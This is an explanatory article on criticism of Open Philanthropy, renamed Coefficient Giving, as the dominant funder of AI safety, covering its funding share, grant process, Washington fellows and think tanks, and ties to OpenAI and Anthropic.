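# Criticism of Open Philanthropy as the dominant funder of AI safety

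## Who is the funder, and how much of AI safety's money does it control?

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, investigates charitable projects and recommends the most promising to donors. It has recommended more grants than any other philanthropic funder for AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Most of the money for those grants comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Some critics accuse the couple of buying influence over AI policy in Washington. Others, many of them inside the field, object to the funder's ties to AI companies or to the caution that comes with depending on one donor. Nearly all of these critics assume that it dominates AI safety funding, but estimates of its share range from about an eighth to 71%, depending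 on which funding is included in the total.

### Origins

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a research group that looks for the global health charities that do the most good per dollar. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its founders and many early staff sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. They searched for problems that other donors neglected, including AI. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), the chief executive, Alexander Berger, dates the first AI work to 2015. In 2016, his colleague Holden Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at 10% or more.

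The field was tiny, so Open Philanthropy's early grants went largely to training people and starting research centres. In 2019 it recommended $250,000 for a side project run by some students linked to Stanford. That programme, now called MATS, runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security, as Berger recounts in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Some of those alumni are on the safety teams of the largest AI companies. The funder has therefore helped to train people whose salaries it does not pay, and a count of its grants would not show this.

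For most of 2022, the field had a second donor with similar ambitions. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund that February and planned to give away at least $100 million within the year, with AI among its priorities. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund's staff resigned, and many grantees never received the money the fund had promised them. This left AI safety groups with one large philanthropic funder. Effective altruism was still reckoning with the collapse in August 2026, according to Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026).

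The new name was meant to signal a move from one main philanthropic partner to several major donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Berger had written in March of that year that Open Philanthropy was separate from Good Ventures largely because it had always hoped to advise many donors. At the time, however, one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz, still accounted for most of the grantmaking and covered the operating costs, as Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page acknowledged.

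### Who can refuse a grant

Suppose a small American nonprofit wants money to test AI models for dangerous abilities. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, it can sometimes answer an open call for proposals, but staff find most grantees themselves. The most common way to miss out on funding may therefore be never hearing from a grantmaker. An interested grantmaker (the "investigator") talks to the group and usually writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague, who can reject the proposal at that stage. The investigation then typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Afterward, the investigator either drops the proposal or argues for it in a longer paper to senior leadership, who decide within a week or two whether to recommend the grant.

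The company that employs the grantmakers generally does not pay grants itself. It sends its recommendation to a separate body, which can be an outside charity that administers donors' funds, an affiliated public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, or Good Ventures. That body does the legal checks and makes the final decision, and no money is promised before then. Over 99.5% of the grants that the company's leadership has approved have been funded, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked for a delay or a cancellation.

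Donors can influence which grants staff propose even if they never use their veto. Tuna chairs the board of the company that recommends the grants, and Moskovitz sits on it with Berger and Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. Staff have long had reason to consider the couple's views before writing anything up. In the partnership's first years, according to an Open Philanthropy page, Good Ventures made the final decision, and staff who disagreed could approach other donors. Open Philanthropy later set a guideline that at least 90% of a programme officer's grantmaking should go to grants that Karnofsky and Tuna "could easily imagine being on board" with, and left up to 10% to the officer's discretion. Staff could therefore drop a proposal early because the donors would dislike it, and the 99.5% figure would not reflect that.

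Luke Muehlhauser, who has led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, says his team passes opportunities that do not suit Good Ventures to other funders it advises. He adds that those funders decline most of the recommendations.

The approval chain has since shortened. By September 2026, a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In one case, 12 days after the first conversation, the organisation approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Applicants wait less, and individual grantmakers now have more power to refuse them.

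### How large is its share?

The figures below are Coefficient Giving's own and come from Berger's two annual accounts, the 2025 announcement of the new name, the September 2026 post and Berger's interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. "Fieldbuilding" means recruiting and training people to work on AI safety.

| Year | All causes | Of which from donors other than Good Ventures | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
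|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $0.7 billion (implied) | over $100 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | over $1 billion | over $200 million | $351 million |
| 2026 (on track) | $2 billion | no figure | over $1 billion |

The last column counts commitments, some of which run for several years, so its ratio to the first column is only approximate. Even so, AI has grown from roughly a quarter of the organisation's giving to about half. Muehlhauser said in late 2024 that AI was a minority of its work, which was correct then but may not be now.

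The figure critics cite most comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has spent years tracing the money behind groups that warn of AI catastrophe. Fortune (2025) reported her estimate that a small group of donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe), with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. In her October 2026 map, she attributed about $2.034 billion of a $2.879 billion total, or 71%, to Coefficient Giving.

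That total mixes past grants with projections. If, hypothetically, $1 billion of Coefficient Giving's amount were still to come and all the other funders' money had already been granted, Coefficient Giving's share of actual grants would be 55%. The 71% is therefore a reasonable guide to where the money is heading, but a less reliable one to who has funded the field so far.

Open Philanthropy's share also depends on whose spending is counted. Weiss-Blatt tracks nonprofits, think tanks and similar groups, but much technical safety research takes place inside AI companies. Members of the rationalist community, the circle around the forum LessWrong that was early to worry about AI, have argued about this. One participant said that people overestimate Open Philanthropy's role in technical research, and noted that its website listed only two grantmakers for the subject. Another replied that it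 was still by far the biggest funder, and put its technical grants at around $50 million a year, in a field of about $400 million a year where the other main employers and funders were the AI companies.

On those numbers, the technical grants came to an eighth of the field. The $50 million is close to the $46 million that Coefficient Giving reports for technical AI safety in 2024, but the $400 million is one person's estimate. Including security and fieldbuilding grants brings the 2024 total to $168 million, which would raise the share to about two-fifths. The relevant share depends on the complaint. Someone worried about who steers technical research should include the companies' spending in the total. For a nonprofit that cannot or does not want to take a company's money, the share is much closer to Weiss-Blatt's 71%.

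### The dispute over 95%

A separate dispute, over how much of the money Open Philanthropy moves comes from Good Ventures, began in late 2024. Good Ventures had withdrawn from several areas, and grantees wanted to know whether other donors would fill the gaps. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and would probably continue to. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, "including specifically for my team".

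Habryka estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Other donors would have to give more than about $32 million a year to supply over 5% of the combined total. His example was a pooled fund with roughly $20 million a year of outside money for four years. (The description fits the Lead Exposure Action Fund, a lead-poisoning project that Open Philanthropy launched in 2024 with $104 million from several donors.) He credited Open Philanthropy with half of the outside money, or $10 million a year, because other people had helped to raise it. It would take about three such funds to reach 5%, and he knew of no others. Counting all of the fund's outside money would still give only about 3%.

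Open Philanthropy's own accounts suggest a lower figure than Habryka's 95%. Berger put other donors at about 15% of the funds "raised or directed" in 2024, and the 2025 figures imply around 20%. Habryka's discount for influence is not enough to justify the 95%, because $100 million of outside money would fit his estimate only if Open Philanthropy deserves credit for less than a third of it. The word "raised" offers him stronger support. If Berger counted the lead fund's four years of money in the year it came in, the annual flow of outside money was much smaller than 15% suggests. Even so, Habryka's estimate was probably too high for 2024, and it was clearly too high for 2025 unless one discounts heavily for influence.

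The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time of the name change that donors other than Good Ventures had given more than $300 million over about two years on the organisation's advice, mostly to global health. Even if as much as $150 million went to AI safety, these donors would have supplied under 30% of the $519 million committed to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and 2025. Their share was very likely lower, since the money not given to global health could also have gone to farm animals and biosecurity. AI policy may be an exception. Muehlhauser singled out his own team, and Habryka conceded that Good Ventures' share could be substantially smaller there.

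Outsiders cannot tell from public records how much of AI safety's money the organisation controls. Berger says that its grants database generally leaves out grants by other donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 list of funders, is based on public grants, and the total of the nonpublic ones was not known when it was compiled. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre on philanthropy, that more donors "are joining all the time", but the AI figures that Coefficient Giving published in September 2026 do not separate these donors' money from Good Ventures'.

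### New money

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, about as much as in the whole of 2025. Its grants have become larger and more frequent. In July it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. That exceeds the $157 million it gave to technical AI safety in all of 2025, across more than 200 grants. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million of the grant is a firm base and $52 million depends on hiring and on the need for computing power. Coefficient Giving is the sole initial funder, though Resolution hopes to raise money from others later. Resolution also plans to pass on a small part of the base to other researchers, so some groups will depend on Coefficient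 Giving indirectly.

The funder also wants to decide which organisations get founded. In September it opened *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, and suggested that staff at the leading AI companies might do more good by starting their own initiatives. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes a much smaller funder, started in 2017 within the Centre for Effective Altruism, that gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000.

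Only fortunes made in AI look large enough to challenge Open Philanthropy's dominance of AI safety funding. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in autumn 2026. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world.

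Berger's much-quoted figure of $40 billion a year refers to possible giving after the two listings. It starts from an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the listings would generate $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the new donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give about $37 billion, which Berger rounded up. The figure covers all causes together, and Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that it is a modelled projection, not a commitment. When asked how much might come to Coefficient Giving, Berger said that "we have basically no idea".

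Coefficient Giving expects its 2026 commitments to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding to reach about $1 billion by the end of the year. The pledges and the projection are not grants to AI safety. Founders who pledged 80% of their equity did not promise it to any particular cause, and the value of a pledge in shares depends on their price when the donor sells. Large sums are also committed to global health. On 30 November 2026, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* funding that brought the three-year total for GiveWell's charities to $4.5 billion.

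The field could remain dependent on the same grantmakers even if it gains new donors. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new wealth. Berger rejects the label "Anthropic Foundation" for his organisation, Coefficient Giving. But if Anthropic's founders do give through it, it will decide where a larger share of the field's money goes, even as Good Ventures provides a smaller share.

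The new donors' fortunes may also shrink at the same time as Moskovitz's. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz, whose foundation holds Anthropic shares, is already heavily exposed to AI. One commenter put the chance of such a crash at 10% or somewhat more. If several rich donors had all made their money from the same few companies, the field would still have close to a single source of funds.

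## Did its money give one donor undue influence over AI policy in Washington?

Open Philanthropy paid to place AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks when few people in government understood the technology. The access this gave the specialists is well documented, but it is harder to establish whether that access changed policy. The best evidence on that question concerns think tanks, although congressional fellows have drawn most of the criticism.

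### The fellows

In *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington*, published by Politico on 13 October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, relayed his list of where they worked. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping then Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer lead Congress's inquiry into AI regulation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI. Others worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

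The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for its 2022 class. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training in how Washington works and then talk to possible hosts. If a fellow and an office choose each other, Horizon pays for one or two years of full-time work. Most fellows had a base salary of $105,000. Zwetsloot did not want the pay to be high enough to attract people who would later turn down a government salary.

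Lazzaro cites the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the legal basis for these salaries. The act lets certain nonprofits, universities and other organisations temporarily lend employees to the government while still paying them. Lazzaro applies it to Capitol Hill as well as to federal agencies, but Senator Ted Cruz, in a letter of 1 July 2024 that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, describes it only as a way to staff agencies. He adds that agencies do not have to report these assignments to the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. Outsiders therefore have no central record to consult. Lazzaro calls the whole operation covert, which is too strong for Horizon, since it publishes profiles of its fellows and their work.

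### Do the fellows serve their backer?

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the AI industry was placing staff in Congress who might write the laws that govern it. "That is a conflict of interest," he said. David Skaggs, a former congressman, also objected to fellows working on matters in which their backer has a stake.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it was separate from Horizon and had no say in screening, training or placing fellows. According to The New American, a conservative magazine hostile to the funder, he said Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy only until they could set up their own legal entity. Zwetsloot said he had run the project independently from the start, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. The Senate offices told Politico that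 they, not the fellows, made the decisions.

These replies still leave room for influence. Horizon's rule would stop a donor who wanted a particular bill, but a donor who only wanted more people in government to worry about advanced AI would not need to break it. An August 2022 document about the fellowship welcomed candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interests, but said the fellowship required no particular worldview. An aide can also shape a bill by choosing what a senator reads, even if the senator makes every decision.

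Horizon also depended heavily on its first backer. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as a separate nonprofit. For 2024, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page compiled from tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both run donor-advised funds, whose donors are not named in those filings, so some, all or none of the money could have come from Moskovitz and Tuna.

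The fellows do not all think alike. The Washington Examiner counts nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and says some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI or against burdensome regulation. Zwetsloot says their work has included auditing AI tools for equity and helping to run the government's free COVID test programme.

No one has shown that a fellow shaped a law, but the closest case involves export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee mentions her work "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted another fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Legislators then added it to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Banks's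 office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the act. Even if the fellow did, national security hawks wanted such controls for their own reasons, and Banks may have needed no persuading.

Stretton could be right without such an example. A tie that could bias a decision is a conflict of interest even if the decision turns out to be unbiased, and in 2023 fellows funded by Open Philanthropy were working on AI rules, a subject on which it had strong views. But Stretton blamed the AI industry, and the fellows' funding came from a charity, though its main donor had invested in Anthropic.

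AI companies were also funding congressional fellows. In December 2023, Politico reported that five of them, including Microsoft and Google, were supporting an American Association for the Advancement of Science programme that had sent six fellows to Senate offices, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. These companies had a more direct commercial interest in AI policy than Open Philanthropy did. If outside funding for congressional staff is improper, the problem extends well beyond Open Philanthropy.

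### Existential risk and present harms

Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who study harms that AI already causes, feared that Open Philanthropy's network was drawing Washington's attention away from those harms and toward existential risk. Bordelon wrote that Congress might neglect more immediate rules that would restrict technology companies. Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions and that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on.

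The complaint holds only if Congress spent time on catastrophic risks that it would otherwise have spent on problems such as discriminatory software, and Bordelon's article does not show that this happened. Industry lobbying is at least as plausible an explanation for the missing rules. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that lawmakers and lobbyists described the industry's campaign as a success and pointed to the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI.

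Work on AI's present harms also had wealthy backers. Cruz's letter cites a 2022 Politico report that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had funded jobs for his associates in the White House science office, which was then working on algorithmic discrimination. The fear that present harms would be crowded out was reasonable in October 2023, when Congress was still deciding what an AI law should cover, but the evidence since then gives it little support.

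### Would licensing entrench the leading companies?

Under a licensing system, a company would need the government's permission to develop or release certain AI systems. Raji argued that only the large, well-funded companies in Open Philanthropy's network could meet the requirements. She said licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further".

There were grounds for suspicion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that safety requirements could include licensing or registration (*Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help*, Los Angeles Times, 2023). In the same article, Marietje Schaake of Stanford advised lawmakers to ask how any company's suggestion would affect its profits. Open Philanthropy had earlier given OpenAI a grant, and a former OpenAI employee was now working for Senator Blumenthal, one of the main supporters of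 licensing in the Senate.

Levine disputed Raji's view of who would bear the cost of regulation, which depends largely on which companies would need a licence. Lawyers and safety testers cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so requiring every developer to have a licence would favour richer companies. If only the most powerful models needed one, the cost would fall on the few companies that build them, and most start-ups would pay nothing. The licence would still make it harder for a new company to catch up with the leaders.

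The AI industry's later conduct counts against the idea that regulation benefits it. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes how AI companies and investors campaigned against AI laws in 2025, with $100 million super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped back the most prominent one. If he had expected regulation to protect OpenAI from competitors, he would have had little reason to fund that campaign. Raji could still be right about a badly designed licence, but she has not shown that Open Philanthropy wanted one to protect particular companies.

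### Think tanks and the White House

Far more of the money went to think tanks than to fellows. Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $55 million and $42 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and of $5.5 million and $10 million to the RAND Corporation, an older institution known for its defence research. Some money reached newer groups indirectly. Rethink Priorities received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance and provided the funding for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which began publishing in 2023, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

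Five of the largest technology companies together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's account. Open Philanthropy gave CSET alone $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Research grants are not lobbying, and the companies' figure covers many issues besides AI, but the comparison gives a sense of how large CSET's funding was. Open Philanthropy's direct lobbying appears much smaller, so lobbying disclosures reveal little about its influence. Legis1 found two reports from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund for the second quarter of 2026, each disclosing $110,000.

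Jason Matheny links several of these institutions. He was CSET's founding director, held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and later became RAND's chief executive. He once sat on Horizon's advisory board, and Zwetsloot had worked at CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used the Freedom of Information Act to trace one appointment. While at the White House, Matheny brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under the 1970 personnel act to help with AI policy. Buchanan later played a leading part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

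The documents also weaken the suggestion that a donor was paying a White House official. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan says he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner itself cautions that his and Matheny's ties to CSET do not mean its donors dictated their views, because donors often choose people who already agree with them. Even so, a donor can make such people's views more prominent in government by funding them, without giving them any instructions.

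The strongest evidence that Open Philanthropy's grantees affected policy concerns RAND. At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week. On 30 October, President Biden signed his executive order on AI, which required companies to report on their most powerful models. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) cites a Politico report from that December that RAND had played a critical role in drafting the order. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, providing initial recommendations for some provisions, according to a September 2024 letter from Cruz to Matheny, also published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). On either account, a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy helped to shape federal policy, though neither shows that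 Open Philanthropy told RAND what to recommend.

Muehlhauser, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, credits most of the concrete progress on worst-case AI risks to dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years", and gives the chip export controls as one example in *lukeprog's quick takes*. Even if Open Philanthropy paid only some of those people, it can hardly claim that such work has no effect. But much of the effect did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration later rescinded a Biden rule restricting chip exports.

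### From an ethics complaint to a partisan attack

In July 2024, Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four federal agencies and accused Moskovitz of paying the salaries of AI staff at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* presents this as evidence that large AI companies were pursuing an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside the government. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, but his foundation is not an AI company, and the letters rely on press reports and don't identify any decision that the fellows he funded changed.

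Cruz had better grounds for requesting records than for his conclusion. He asked for the name, duties and written agreement of everyone working at the Commerce Department under such an arrangement, which would have helped fill the gap in reporting. He has also acknowledged the problem Horizon was set up to address. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation that recommends Horizon to donors, quotes his remark that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI.

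In November 2025, David Sacks, the venture capitalist advising Trump on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by Moskovitz and other effective altruists, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). His evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Many other differences between the two countries could also explain that gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wants to realise its benefits.

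Sacks's account is also hard to reconcile with Raji's. Raji thought the network would help the leading AI companies by shutting out their competitors, while Sacks thinks it has turned the public against the leading companies' product.

The attacks broadened in 2026. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the campaign group Bull Moose Project, sets Coefficient Giving's $3.9 billion in grants beside $135 million in political donations, all to Democrats. That is good evidence that the donations were partisan, but not that the grants were, and Horizon's placements in Republican offices count against partisanship in the grants. In September, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn of AI's harms. According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026),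 Sacks suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had prompted new calls for regulation, was "orchestrated".

Senior Pentagon officials joined in that month, and one called effective altruism's ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interprets the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. If so, it had not worked by late September, when a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Grants may have contributed to that belief, but the public had also just heard loud warnings from Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

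## Do ties to OpenAI and Anthropic compromise its grants?

Stretton complained about the Horizon fellows partly because their backer, Open Philanthropy, had links to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those links date to 2016 and involve friendship and marriage as well as money. Open Philanthropy disclosed the most personal ones early and in unusual detail. The most important one today is a block of Anthropic shares whose profits will go to philanthropy.

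### From Asana to Anthropic

In 2016, Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz co-founded and ran, according to Bordelon. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit that Altman had helped to found. No evidence connects the investment to the grant, although a suspicious reader could see the grant as a returned favour.

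Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed in its account of the grant that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, then its executive director. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It did not list Altman's investment in Asana among these disclosures, but should have.

Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. He left in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped launch Anthropic with her brother and other former OpenAI employees. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic that year and also served as a nonvoting observer on its board.

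By October 2023, Muehlhauser was one of Anthropic's four directors. He stepped down the following year. Matheny had joined the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose directors, a few months after Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND. A RAND spokesperson told Bordelon that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic in early 2025.

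Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic raise at least four separate concerns, which critics often treat as one conflict of interest. A remedy for one may do nothing to address another.

| Concern | What would show it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal profit | A donor or grantmaker stands to make money from an AI company's success | Giving up the shares, or staying out of related decisions |
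| Profit to the foundation | Grants or policy work protect the value of shares the foundation owns | Selling the shares, or giving them to a charity with no role in AI |
| Favour to friends | A friend's organisation gets money or leniency that similar ones do not | Recusal, and review by someone without the tie |
| Shared outlook | Grantees who agree with the companies do better than equally good ones who disagree | Funders with different views |

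### Was the OpenAI grant a mistake?

Open Philanthropy said openly that it expected most of the grant's benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, to oversee safety and governance work with one other director, and to argue for alignment research. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy gave it general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Levine's later description of the grant, "to support work on AI safety", is therefore too narrow.

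Open Philanthropy made the grant on the assumption that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. That prediction has held up well, but the process behind it was weaker. Open Philanthropy singled out OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates for a partnership based largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. It did not say which advisers it had relied on.

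In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back within days. In a later argument on LessWrong, one critic said the grant had been an obvious mistake from the start. He wrote that it gave Open Philanthropy little control over OpenAI, while giving the company a reputation for safety and encouraging people to work there. He also thought the money had sped up OpenAI's research. He wrote that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses. That implies total spending of about $32 million, so the grant's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third.

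Defenders replied that the grant was never meant to speed up OpenAI. One pointed out that prediction markets had given Altman a real chance of not returning to the company, and that if he hadn't, nobody would call the grant's effect on governance underwhelming. Another participant thought the price of the board seat was reasonable and the mistake was not keeping it. In *what happened to the openphil openai board seat*, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalls that Altman offered the seat casually, and cautions that it is hard to show what any one director changed.

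The defenders are right about the purpose, but Open Philanthropy also wrote that general support would probably be beneficial on its own, so it bears some responsibility for the acceleration. As for influence, Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, was among the directors who fired Altman, but she answered to OpenAI's mission and had no duty to her former employer. Open Philanthropy also learned little from its informal ties to OpenAI. When asked in 2022 about agreements that barred former OpenAI staff from criticising the company, Karnofsky said he did not know whether OpenAI used them.

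The OpenAI grant looks more like a bet on access that mostly failed than a favour to friends. The friendships may still have made Open Philanthropy too confident in the bet. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us" and counted existing personal relationships as an advantage.

### Who gains from the Anthropic shares?

In 2023, Moskovitz told Bordelon that any returns from Anthropic "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that it was "misguided" to think that financial interests motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees.

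The couple later went beyond the pledge. In early 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit so they would not personally profit from selling it, according to a New York Times report quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) puts the stake at $500 million. Because a gift is harder to take back than a pledge, the transfer largely answers the charge that Moskovitz and Tuna want to enrich themselves.

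It does not answer the same charge about Karnofsky. From 2021 until he left in 2024, he held senior posts at Open Philanthropy while his wife, Daniela Amodei, was a co-founder and the president of Anthropic. The company was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading on 19 November 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Amodei has pledged four-fifths of her equity to charity, but the remaining fifth would still be a fortune. Nobody has shown that Karnofsky steered a grant to help Anthropic, but for about three years one of the most powerful people in AI safety funding had a family interest in a company that the field needed to scrutinise.

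Moskovitz's pledge also does not address the problem in the second row of the table, and arguably makes it worse. If the profits go to philanthropy, the philanthropy has more to spend when Anthropic does well. Even a grantmaker who cared only about preventing an AI catastrophe could hesitate to support a campaign that might halve the value of the shares.

### How large is the stake?

Kevin Bass gave the most specific figure, writing on X as kevinnbass (2026) that Good Ventures held the shares and that their value had risen from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He called for a congressional investigation.

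Public records do not confirm this. The tax data in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* end before the transfer, in June 2024, when the foundation had $7.94 billion in total assets. Levine declined to tell the New York Times which nonprofit had received the stake, and the newspaper said only that it would be worth billions. But Bass's starting figure matches Fortune's, and his growth rate is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and its value after the first day of trading was about 28 times that. New share issues would have diluted the stake, but it could still easily have grown 15-fold by the summer of 2026.

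If Bass is right, a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Good Ventures about $770 million. That is about twice the $377 million the foundation paid out in the year to June 2024, but closer to its share of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. The immediate effect on grants would be much smaller, since a foundation that spent a tenth of its assets each year would have about $77 million less to give.

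The incentive is therefore real even if the exact figure is wrong, but there is little sign that it has changed what the donors say. On the day of the listing, Moskovitz said that AI was "moving too fast" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, which could easily reduce the value of the shares. His statement is better evidence of his own motives than of how grantmakers behave, since they might still avoid proposals that threaten the endowment without being asked.

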